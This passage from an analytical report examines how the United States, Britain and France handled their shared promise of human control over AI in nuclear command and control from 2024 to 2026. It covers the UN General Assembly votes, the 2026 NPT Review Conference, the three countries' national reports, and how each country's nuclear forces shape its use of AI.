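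Israel endorsed the American Declaration after the nuclear clause was removed but, unlike four other nuclear-armed states, did not endorse the Blueprint. These choices are weak evidence of its views on AI, because Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and could hardly sign a rule on how to control them.

Russia objected to the kind of language the allies used. In a comment to the United Nations that the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024, it called human control of AI-enabled weapons "an important constraint". But it opposed putting terms such as "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The same objection could be made against "control and involvement" and "critical" in the joint paper. Vague terms had helped the three allies agree, but they also gave Russia a respectable reason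 to refuse.

Allied unity was still of some use because it gave diplomats a finished sentence and let Dean present human control as something three nuclear powers had accepted. It also helped with governments that disliked the Declaration, since the Seoul clause did not come from a purely American text. The version that went to dozens of states with no nuclear decisions to make kept the words about informing and executing, but it called human control crucial rather than promising it. Unity could not bring China to accept the full commitment. To get any agreement with Beijing, Washington accepted a text that covered much less than the one Britain and France had signed in 2022.

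## Common and separate votes at the United Nations, and a British–French agreement, 2025

In October 2025 Mexican diplomats brought a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command and control to the UN General Assembly, the first the Assembly had considered. The draft cited both versions of the promise, the broad one of 2022 and the narrow one from Lima. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it. In a vote six days later, the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which the United Kingdom and France co-sponsored.

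These votes are good evidence about American influence because delegations cast them in public on known dates, and some governments gave reasons. Washington had also reversed its position on the general resolution since 2024, so the votes show whether its two nuclear allies did the same.

### What resolution 80/23 asks of nuclear states

Mexico began consultations in July 2025. On 30 October it presented its draft to the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament proposals before the Assembly's final vote. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate said that the text had no budgetary implications and set up no new process. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft with Mexico, and ten more states joined as co-sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland.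 None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23. In its four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that sets out what the Assembly wants done, the Assembly:

1. demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated;
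2. urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they carry this out;
3. stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in the existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings;
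4. puts the subject on its agenda for the following year.

Such resolutions do not bind states in law, so even "demands" has only political force.

The Assembly's demand in the first paragraph is broader than the 2022 joint commitment in one respect, because it covers whole systems and not only "critical" actions. But its term "oversight" may be weaker than the commitment's "involvement", because an operator who watches an automatic process and can stop it is overseeing it. The text pairs "oversight" with "control" and defines neither.

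The second paragraph would demand more of the three governments. They had already published a promise of human control, but very little about how they keep it. "Operationalizing" would require them to explain which steps a person must perform and what that person must be able to check.

The preamble, which gives the Assembly's reasons, divides the earlier commitments oddly. One paragraph takes note of the Lima statement by China and the United States on the decision to use nuclear weapons, and urges "other similar explicit declarations". The next credits France and the United Kingdom with the broader promise about informing and executing decisions, but doesn't name the United States, which had also signed it. Someone who read only the resolution would conclude that the two European allies had promised more than the United States. Mexico did not explain the arrangement when it presented the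 text.

### The votes on resolution 80/23

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates the votes on both AI resolutions to 6 November, but the UN General Assembly's official *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives that date only for the general resolution and 31 October for the nuclear one. The three allies' statement on the nuclear text, headed "After the vote", is also dated 31 October.

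On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the Central African Republic had also voted no in committee.

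Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted no, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Pakistan's abstention is the most surprising, because the country had endorsed the Seoul clause on human control a year earlier.

The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that asked for votes on the text or parts of it. The preamble paragraph, which warns that malfunctions, intrusions, biases and "hallucinations" could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, passed by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. The operative paragraph, which puts the subject on the next year's agenda, passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against both.

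The three allies' vote on the agenda is more revealing, because that paragraph only schedules another discussion and makes no claim about AI. They voted against having a platform for talks on the human role in these systems, which a Singapore commentary, RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, calls "a key platform" and credits the resolution with creating.

### The explanation France read for all three

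On the day of the committee vote, France delivered a joint explanation of vote, a statement of delegations' reasons for their vote. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers nine nuclear texts and devotes three sentences to this one. The three countries said they could not support the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

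The last of these sentences repeats the 2022 commitment almost word for word. By October 2025 Donald Trump had been back in office for nine months, so the American part of the commitment had outlasted the administration that made it. The sentence also includes the United States alongside Britain and France, whereas Mexico's preamble had omitted the United States.

The 2022 paper did not mention AI, whereas in 2025 a French diplomat read the same sentence aloud directly after one about AI. That is a real change from the silence Fayet had described two years earlier. The choice of speaker means little, because Britain and the United States each read statements for other groups of states at the same session.

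Critics can easily charge the three with inconsistency, because they promise human control but voted against a resolution that demands it. Egypt's delegate came close to doing so, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), regretting that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's attempts to find common ground. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, written for the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, Bjertén and Varella (2025) see "grave danger" in nuclear-armed states and some of their allies opposing the text or abstaining.

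The three governments reply that their commitment stands and that the text was unbalanced. This reply has some merit, since a government can support a principle and still reject a particular resolution about it. The preamble does mention benefits of AI, but mainly for disarmament, such as better verification. It leaves out the benefits that military planners hope for, such as software that recognises a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its signal for an attack. India, which abstained, argued that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Some supporters agreed in part. Switzerland voted yes but thought the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws, which it thought confused general digital risks with those specific to AI.

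But a complaint about balance explains an abstention much better than a vote against. Other states that made the same complaint abstained or voted yes. The complaint also does not explain why the three opposed the agenda paragraph.

They probably had other reasons that they did not publish, most likely an objection to the request that they publish their doctrine. In Seoul all three had endorsed a clause on human control in their own words, with a reservation about the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, so neither the principle nor a reference to disarmament can have been unacceptable in itself. The Assembly's text also asked them to explain their practice and to keep discussing it in a forum where states without nuclear weapons have a large majority.

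Russia gave that second reason openly. It argued that such talks belong primarily among states with nuclear weapons, that the initiative was premature, and that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control. The three allies did not use these arguments, and in their statement they criticised a nuclear-weapon state's "dangerous nuclear rhetoric" in support of a war of aggression, a clear reference to Russia. They still voted as Russia did on both paragraphs and the whole text.

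### How allies without nuclear weapons voted

Most of the allies that rely on American extended deterrence abstained. Voting yes would have put them on the opposite side from the United States, and voting no would have looked like opposition to human control.

| First Committee, 31 October 2025 | Technical flaws of AI | Agenda for the next year | Whole resolution | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
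| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | Against | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| 27 NATO members without nuclear weapons | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | None listed |
| Belgium and Canada | Abstained | In favour | Abstained | None listed |
| Japan | Abstained | In favour | Abstained | Need to balance risks and opportunities |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained | None listed |
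| Australia | In favour | In favour | In favour | Signals the need for human control and openness about doctrine |

Japan explained its abstention on 3 November. Its delegate recognised the importance of the subject and praised Mexico for consulting widely and revising the draft, but said Japan had abstained because of "the need to strike a balance" between AI's risks and its opportunities. The three nuclear allies had raised nearly the same objection, though Japan drew a milder conclusion from it. Japan also said it wanted to continue the discussion with Mexico, which was consistent with its vote for the agenda paragraph.

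Australia also relies on American extended deterrence, yet it voted for every part of the resolution. Its delegate called the text "an important demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Australia would have liked more on the opportunities of AI, but it welcomed the message that other states expect nuclear powers to be open about their policies and doctrines. It also noted that the resolution supported the existing commitments of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. A close American ally therefore saw no conflict between the text and existing American commitments. This is a bigger problem for the three governments than criticism from campaigners.

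South Korea was the only one of these allies to vote against any part of the text. Its vote against the paragraph on technical flaws is hard to explain, because the country had hosted the Seoul summit and was leading the general resolution on military AI at the same session. On 3 November its delegate explained its position on another nuclear resolution but did not mention this one.

The 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons all abstained on the whole text, and Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from any of them. They may have agreed on this beforehand, since all of them sit in the Nuclear Planning Group with American and British officials, or they may have arrived separately at an obvious compromise. Belgium and Canada voted differently from the others on the agenda paragraph, so any coordination was fairly loose.

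At the same session, all 29 allies and South Korea joined the three nuclear powers in opposing a broader resolution that called for faster nuclear disarmament, while Japan and Australia abstained. On the AI resolution, the 29, South Korea and Japan abstained, and Australia voted in favor. The allies followed their nuclear protectors less closely on AI than on disarmament. This may be because they found it hard to vote against human control, or simply because Mexico's text on AI was milder.

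ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits partly to the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The allies' votes complicate that division, because more than thirty states without nuclear weapons depend on an ally's, and nearly all of them voted neither for nor against the resolution.

### Why Britain and France left Washington on resolution 80/58

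The second resolution, 80/58, concerns AI in the military domain as a whole. Its main sponsors were the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits. According to Klare, the resolution urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and arranges a three-day exchange of views in 2026.

The First Committee adopted the draft resolution on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. The United States voted no both times, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Britain and France voted yes, and they had already put their names to the draft when the sponsors submitted it.

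In the UN General Assembly, the United States cast the only vote against three of the paragraphs that delegations voted on separately. Its allies Britain and France supported all three.

The United States voted for the 2024 version, but in 2025 it objected that the new text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. In a passage quoted by Bjertén and Varella, the American delegation also called attempts to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Klare links the reversal to President Trump's stated aim of global dominance in AI.

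None of this language appears in the joint explanation on the nuclear resolution, where the only objection is that the text neglected AI's benefits. If American officials had dictated the explanation, it would probably include some of their arguments about sovereignty. The three governments seem more likely to have drafted it together and kept to the objection they could all accept.

The three countries' differing interests best explain why they voted together on one resolution but not on the other. Resolution 80/23 asked states with nuclear weapons to publish information about some of their most secret systems. Resolution 80/58 offered three days of talks and asked for nothing that Britain and France guard as closely as nuclear command. It grew out of the REAIM process, which both countries had supported.

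The other nuclear powers' votes support this explanation. Pakistan, China and India all abstained on the nuclear resolution. Pakistan co-sponsored the general one, and China and India neither opposed it nor abstained on it. Like Britain and France, these states were more cautious about the text that concerned their own arsenals, but they had no American alliance to protect.

American pressure could explain the allies' no votes on the nuclear resolution, but this is less likely. The United States opposed both resolutions, and its allies joined it on only one. Britain, which is more exposed to American coercion than France, also voted differently from the United States on 80/58, as France did. American officials could have applied pressure only on the nuclear vote, where they had more at stake, but no published evidence shows that they did, and both allies had enough reason of their own to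 vote no.

The three do not vote together on nuclear questions merely out of habit, and at the same session they disagreed publicly when their interests differed. Britain and France opposed a resolution on a meeting about helping victims of nuclear weapons and cleaning up contaminated land, while the United States abstained. The United States voted against a new group of experts on verifying disarmament, citing the expense, and France voted for it. The United States also cast the only vote against the annual resolution on the nuclear test-ban treaty, which Britain supported.

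Voting on a third AI-related text, a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, followed the same pattern. The Assembly passed it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted no, while Britain and France neither voted no nor abstained.

The general resolution is an unusually direct test of policy diffusion, because the United States openly turned against UN discussion of military AI between the 2024 and 2025 votes, and its allies had to vote soon afterwards. Neither Britain nor France followed. A year is a short time for a policy to spread, but both could have abstained if they wanted an easy way to show loyalty.

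### The Northwood Declaration

Britain and France had also made a nuclear agreement without the United States that summer. On 10 July 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and President Emmanuel Macron issued the Northwood Declaration, named after a British military headquarters on the edge of London. The declaration states that the two countries' nuclear forces are independent but can be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. It does not specify what the response would be.

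The declaration builds on older cooperation. Since 1995 the two governments have maintained that they cannot imagine a threat to the vital interests of one that would not also threaten those of the other. Under a 2010 treaty they share facilities for research on the safety and reliability of their warheads. The main addition in 2025 was a Nuclear Steering Group, led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, which is to give political direction and coordinate nuclear policy, capabilities and operations.

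The published declaration does not mention AI or nuclear command, control and communications, and it does not repeat the 2022 promise of human control. There is therefore no public evidence that Britain and France have agreed anything between themselves about AI in nuclear command.

The steering group could still take up the subject, since "operations" is a broad word. Two governments that wanted to coordinate their forces in a crisis would have to exchange assessments quickly. If software had filtered or summarised one government's assessment, the other would need to know that before relying on it. This is an inference from what coordination requires, and nothing published shows that the group has discussed it.

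The group also puts Britain in an unusual position, because British officials now meet the Americans in the Nuclear Planning Group and the French in a steering group that has no American members. They could tell the French about an American safeguard or the Americans about a French objection, although secrecy rules would limit how much technical detail they could share. By the autumn, the new arrangement had not visibly drawn Britain and France away from the United States, at least on AI. Less than four months after Northwood, France read out the human-control commitment on behalf of all three countries.

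## The commitment under a changed American policy, 2026

The promise of human control had survived nine months of the second Trump administration when France read it out in October 2025. This was a modest test, because the promise took up one line of a joint statement on nine resolutions. A harder test came in the spring of 2026, when each government described its own nuclear policy to the NPT Review Conference in New York. By then Washington had turned against UN talks on military AI and was pressing its own forces to adopt the technology faster.

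### Three national reports

The American report, which the Arms Control Association dates to May 2026, promises to keep "a human 'in the loop'" in every case, both for informing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use and for executing them. The sentence is an edited version of one in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The new version drops those four words.

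The cut could strengthen or weaken the promise. It removes the loophole left by the undefined word "critical". But the old text required a human for every critical action, while the new one requires only "a human" for informing the President. A lawyer could argue that one officer who reads the final summary is enough, however many models helped produce it. The drafter may also have intended neither result and only wanted a shorter sentence.

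The Pentagon does not plan to update the Nuclear Posture Review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, so the 2022 text will have no direct successor. This makes the national report more important than such documents usually are, because it gives the Trump administration's own version of the commitment in a forum where other governments could ask about it. The United States told the conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

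France relied on the joint paper instead. Its report cites the commitment of August 2022 in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. A UN library record for France (2025) lists a French report covering 2022 to 2026. If this is the report that the Association describes, France repeated the commitment about a year before the American report came out. The joint paper now seems to serve as French national policy on AI in nuclear command.

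The UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21*, published in March 2025, repeats the 2021 sentence on political control almost unchanged in its passage on launch authority. The passage lacks the word "human", which the Ministry of Defence had added in 2022.

According to the draft, some topics were left out for length and would appear in the final version. The UK Government published that version, *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*, on 26 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's factsheet on the human in the loop, reviewed that July, covers the American, French and Russian reports, but its latest British entry is the Seoul text of 2024. This suggests that the final British report added little on AI, although the factsheet could easily have missed a sentence.

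The reports follow a format that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states adopted in 2013, so similar headings are not evidence of copying. Differences in wording are better evidence. Washington went back to "in the loop", France cited the allied text, and the British draft kept its older phrase about political control. If the allies were copying Washington's language, the American phrase should have begun to appear in their documents by now. The British and French texts of 2025 also came before the American report, so it cannot have been their model.

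### How human control dropped out of the conference text

On 6 May, the conference's president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), but some wanted a specific requirement about decisions on nuclear use, and some thought the draft did too little about AI in NC3.

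The later drafts went the other way. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compared the second and third revisions the day before the conference ended, and *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) compared the third revision with the last text.

| Draft | Size | Human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 6 May | 13 pages | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
| Second revision | 93 operative paragraphs | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", and steps to reduce the risks of AI |
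| Third revision, 21 May | 45 operative paragraphs | No mention of human control; "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Last text, 22 May | 8 pages | No language on AI in nuclear command and control, by Rauf's account |

The accounts do not fully agree. ICAN France's *TNP 2026* (2026), an analysis by the French branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, describes the references to human control and AI in the last text as weakened rather than gone. This description may include the general line on emerging technologies among those references.

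Rauf attributes the loss to Russia, which he says was alone in opposing the AI language in earlier drafts. No other published account confirms this, but it fits what Russia had already told the United Nations about undefined terms such as "human involvement". ICAN France's account gives Rauf's claim some indirect support. It accuses the French ambassador of insisting on removing a reference to the "urgency" of preventing nuclear war, and it names Britain among the states that helped France weaken the humanitarian language, but it blames no particular government for the change on human control. Given its other complaints about France, the group would probably have blamed France for this change too if it had had grounds.

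The three allies also had little reason to object, because they had already published the principle that the draft called on them to affirm. The General Assembly resolution they opposed in 2025 had also called on them to explain how they apply that principle.

A competing explanation draws on *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), which reports that the five nuclear powers worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the document. But the commitments it describes concern the number of nuclear weapons and their weight in military doctrines, while the sentence on human control was general and concerned neither. The conference president was also cutting the text by half to seek agreement, so one firm objection might have been enough to remove a sentence that nobody was prepared to defend.

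Britain, at least, was prepared to support the conference president's final draft, according to British Pugwash's *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a summary of a meeting in Parliament that June. Although Britain had been urging other nuclear states since 2022 to promise human control, it was willing to let the conference of some 130 states drop the subject if that allowed them to agree on the rest. Such trades are ordinary in diplomacy, but this one suggests that the government values the promise more as a statement of its own policy than as a rule for others.

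There was no agreed document. On 22 May Viet announced that consensus was impossible, mainly because of a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, and Iran refused to accept it. This was the third failure in a row, and it had nothing to do with AI.

The conference also lost a procedure that other states could have used to test the promise. The third revision would have given each of the five nuclear powers a session in open plenary at future conferences, where other states could question its national report. The UN disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. A state could have asked the American delegation what "a human in the loop" means for software that filters warning data. Rauf reports that the last text made these discussions private.

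Russia, China and Iran then blocked Viet's proposal for a purely procedural decision on strengthening the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). France had backed an American proposal for what appears to be the same kind of decision, and Britain had published its hope for agreement on transparency and accountability. So the three allies, at least formally, supported more questioning, which is hard to reconcile with their 2025 vote against even keeping AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda. They may find questions about a report they have written easier to manage than an annual debate on a text by Mexico. Elbahtimy notes that the five had collectively been reluctant to accept such sessions. The next Review Conference is in 2031.

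### Five promises and no talks about them

All five NPT nuclear powers have now published statements about human control. Russia's national report, in an unofficial machine translation, gives "human involvement and judgment" a "decisive role" in nuclear matters, so Russia evidently accepts such terms in a document that it alone can interpret. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for all relevant weapons systems to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions".

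The five powers could most naturally compare these promises in the P5 process, their own series of meetings on the treaty. Britain chaired it before and during the Review Conference, according to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), and France was to take over in the summer. France told the conference that as chair it would support measures to reduce strategic risks, an end to the production of material for nuclear weapons, the test-ban treaty, talks on strategic stability, and more openness about national reports. AI is not on this list, though the first item is broad enough to include it.

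France set the condition that the stability talks be "on an equitable basis", because France and Britain are in a "radically different situation" from states with disproportionate arsenals. This condition groups France with Britain and, at least by number of weapons, the United States with Russia.

The three still acted together. On 21 May, the day the human-control wording was dropped from the draft, they issued a joint statement encouraging all five powers to join multilateral talks on strategic stability. They also endorsed confidence-building measures on the monitoring of nuclear tests, a subject on which Washington had been pressing China. China's disarmament director had already said in April that his country had "no interest" in such talks. After the conference, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the conditions for a strategic dialogue were lacking (Arms Control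 Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

By September the five nuclear-weapon states had still held no sustained discussions on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice, according to Daryl Kimball's *Arms Control Today* editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would go beyond a promise that a person will be present, because they would build restraint into the command system, much as a coded lock builds it into a warhead. They would also require trusting one automated system to restrain another, and the five states would have to discuss systems that none of them wants to describe.

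### An empty American seat in Geneva, and talks with China

From 15 to 17 June 2026, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for the first UN gathering devoted to military AI. This was the exchange of views that Britain and France had co-sponsored in 2025 and the United States had voted against. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) lists the United States among the countries that stayed away.

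Most of the discussion concerned conventional war, including the American Maven system, which had helped identify targets in Iran that spring. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The proposed remedies ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia opposed anything binding, and South Korea suggested that states consider next steps for the General Assembly in the autumn. Because the United States was absent, the three allies could not have presented their 2022 commitment there together, although it was one of the few existing rules on the subject.

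The United States was meanwhile willing to discuss AI directly with China. President Donald Trump's visit to China in May had produced talk of "denuclearization" but, by Trump's account, no Chinese commitments. The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying, according to VOA, that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

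This is formally less than Joe Biden and Xi achieved in Lima in 2024, when both governments published nearly the same sentence about nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is far broader, since it would apply to every military decision made with AI, presumably including nuclear ones. But "involved" is a weaker standard than "control", and without an agreed text either side can later deny that it accepted even that. It is safer to treat Shenzhen as a sign that both leaders find the principle acceptable in conversation than as a new commitment.

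The American positions in Geneva and Shenzhen conflict less than they appear to. In 2025 American diplomats attacked UN governance of AI, but not human control. An understanding between two presidents creates no institution and gives other states no vote. It also leaves out Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons and a direct interest in what Washington and Beijing decide.

The broadest appeal of the year came from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, who ended their first review conference on 4 December by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned about AI in command, control, communication and "early warning systems", according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Their appeal covered more than the Lima statement because it named early warning.

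All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The three allies stayed away in protest against the treaty, and their absence had little to do with AI, since none of them has ever attended the treaty's meetings, even as an observer. Supporters of the treaty believe they can influence the nuclear powers anyway. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had just extended compensation for test victims. The timing is at most weak evidence of the treaty's influence, because both issues have long had domestic supporters.

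### Why the promise outlasted the change of course

The United States did not retreat from its nuclear commitment, so Britain and France had no retreat to follow. Washington did change its position on who should make rules for military AI. The best evidence of whether the two allies followed that change is still the 2025 votes, in which both supported the UN exchange. The exchange went ahead in June 2026 without the United States.

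Britain and France largely ignored the change in American policy and kept it out of their nuclear diplomacy, but "resisted" would be too strong a word. Voting for three days of talks required little of them, and six months later they signed a joint statement on nuclear policy with the United States. Ignoring the change is not what fear of abandonment would predict. The American commitment to Europe looked weaker in 2026 than it had for years, and Britain was among the ten NATO countries consulting or planning to consult France about French nuclear deterrence. An ally anxious to keep American favour could easily have adopted the American position on AI.

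The administration discarded much of its predecessor's policy on AI but kept this sentence, partly because the promise hardly restricts what the armed forces want to do. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who in March 2026 described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander credited them with "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams" and linked this to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. Two months later the administration promised a human in the loop for informing the President's decisions. That promise is compatible with the command's use of AI as long as a person reads what the software produces.

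The promise also protects the President's power. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons, or stop a launch, would take authority from the only person American practice allows to decide. An administration that defends executive power and national sovereignty has no reason to want that. The promise is also a statement of American policy, with no inspectors or committee, so the objection that American diplomats raised against the UN resolution does not apply to it.

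Congress made the commitment harder to drop. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. That helps explain why a human remains in the executing stage, but it cannot explain the other half of the commitment, on informing the President, because the quoted principle does not mention it.

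The word "informing" is therefore the best place to look for allied influence. American officials had repeated it in a joint statement with Britain and France in October 2025, and dropping it a few months later would have contradicted that statement. That may have been one reason to keep it. But the word was also in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which is clearly the source of the rest of the American sentence, including the human "in the loop" and the decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use. The American drafters seem to have worked from the review's text, so they would not have needed an ally to remind them of the word.

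## How doctrine and forces lead the three states to different uses of AI

The three governments have made nearly the same promise about informing a nuclear decision, but an American President would need the information much faster than the other two leaders. The President would have minutes to decide whether to launch silo-based missiles before an attack destroyed them. A British Prime Minister or a French President could wait, because the country's submarine on patrol would survive. This difference probably affects where each country uses AI more than the wording of any declaration does.

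### Silos and launch under attack

Launching under attack means firing land-based missiles after sensors report incoming warheads but before the warheads arrive. This requires good warning, which the United States lacked when the Soviet Union built the first intercontinental missile in 1957. The missile could reach American territory in less than thirty minutes, and the American bomber-warning radars of the time could not detect it. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, date the first network of missile-warning radars to 1961 and the satellites that completed it to the 1970s.

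Soviet submarines then added the threat of a strike on the silos from much closer range. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer. According to the National Security Archive (2019), launch on warning and launch under attack entered the main American war plan under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan.

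Satellites take the first few minutes of a missile's half-hour flight to detect the launch. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would take about seven minutes after the President's decision to reach high altitude. The Congressional Research Service reports that, allowing for mechanical and administrative steps, some analysts give the President less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Software that cut two minutes from the assessment would increase that time by more than a fifth.

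The pressure will last as long as the United States keeps missiles in silos, and the Air Force plans to start replacing Minuteman in 2029 with Sentinel, a new silo missile. Cortino and Murphy expect weapons such as Russia's Avangard, a manoeuvring hypersonic glider, to make tracking harder and shorten the time to decide.

Admiral Richard Correll, now head of US Strategic Command, opposed lowering the alert level of the land-based missiles in written answers to senators before his confirmation hearing in October 2025. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he called them the most responsive part of the American force. He argued that they deter anything short of a full-scale attack on the United States, since an enemy would have to hit so many dispersed targets. Much of that argument would hold even if no President ever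 launched under attack, because the enemy would still have to aim at every silo. With the missiles on high alert, an attacker also risks hitting silos that are already empty.

The United States could also withstand the loss of its silos. Each missile normally carries one warhead, so losing all 400 would remove less than a quarter of the 1,770 warheads with operational forces, and the submarines at sea would keep theirs. Since American policy does not rely on launching under attack, the time pressure is partly a choice. But a President can launch under attack only if the warning system is fast enough, which gives the United States a reason, not shared by its two allies, to want AI-assisted warning.

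### Submarines that can wait

Neither Britain nor France has silos. British governments have said since the late 1990s that the submarine on patrol is at several days' notice to fire, and the letters of last resort provide for an attack that kills the Prime Minister. Fayet writes that French forces are configured for a second strike and for a single, unrepeatable warning shot meant to restore deterrence. She adds that they do not depend on an advanced detection system and that France had no early-warning system of its own when she wrote in 2023. For these reasons, AI was "officially not a concern" for the credibility of the French deterrent.

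Some British and French weapons are still vulnerable on the ground or in port. An attack could destroy French Rafales at their bases and, in the 2030s, British F-35As as well. Those losses would weaken either country but not disarm it.

Waiting is safe only while the submarine stays hidden, and AI could make it easier to find. General Pierre Réal, a French officer whose paper Fayet cites, expected AI to identify and track enemy strategic systems, including submarines, far more efficiently than present methods. An adversary could use AI the same way against France. Britain would be more exposed because it has no nuclear-armed aircraft to fall back on. If the Royal Navy believed Russia could follow the boat on patrol, Britain would have a stronger motive for fast warning than the United States has now. Fayet writes that states without confidence in their second strike could invest heavily in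 AI detection and prepare to launch on warning.

For now, Britain and France have more reason to use AI to protect their submarines than to speed up their leaders' decisions. AI could help them detect forces hunting the submarines, maintain the equipment on board and get messages through damaged networks. This is an inference from the forces they have, since neither government has published such a programme for its nuclear submarines.

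### What US Strategic Command plans

American commanders talk about AI in their nuclear mission far more openly than British or French ones, and they talk mainly about speed. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He also wanted "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. Cotton also thought AI would help integrate conventional and nuclear forces, which would bring software built for ordinary operations closer to nuclear planning.

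In 2025 a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers described more specific uses. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* lists faster decision cycles, quick and secure delivery of orders, intelligence processing, maintenance and logistics. The officers insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, but they wanted humans "in or at least on the loop", in TWZ's paraphrase. "On the loop" is a weaker standard than the American government's promise to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, because it could allow a system to reroute a launch order by itself while an operator watched.

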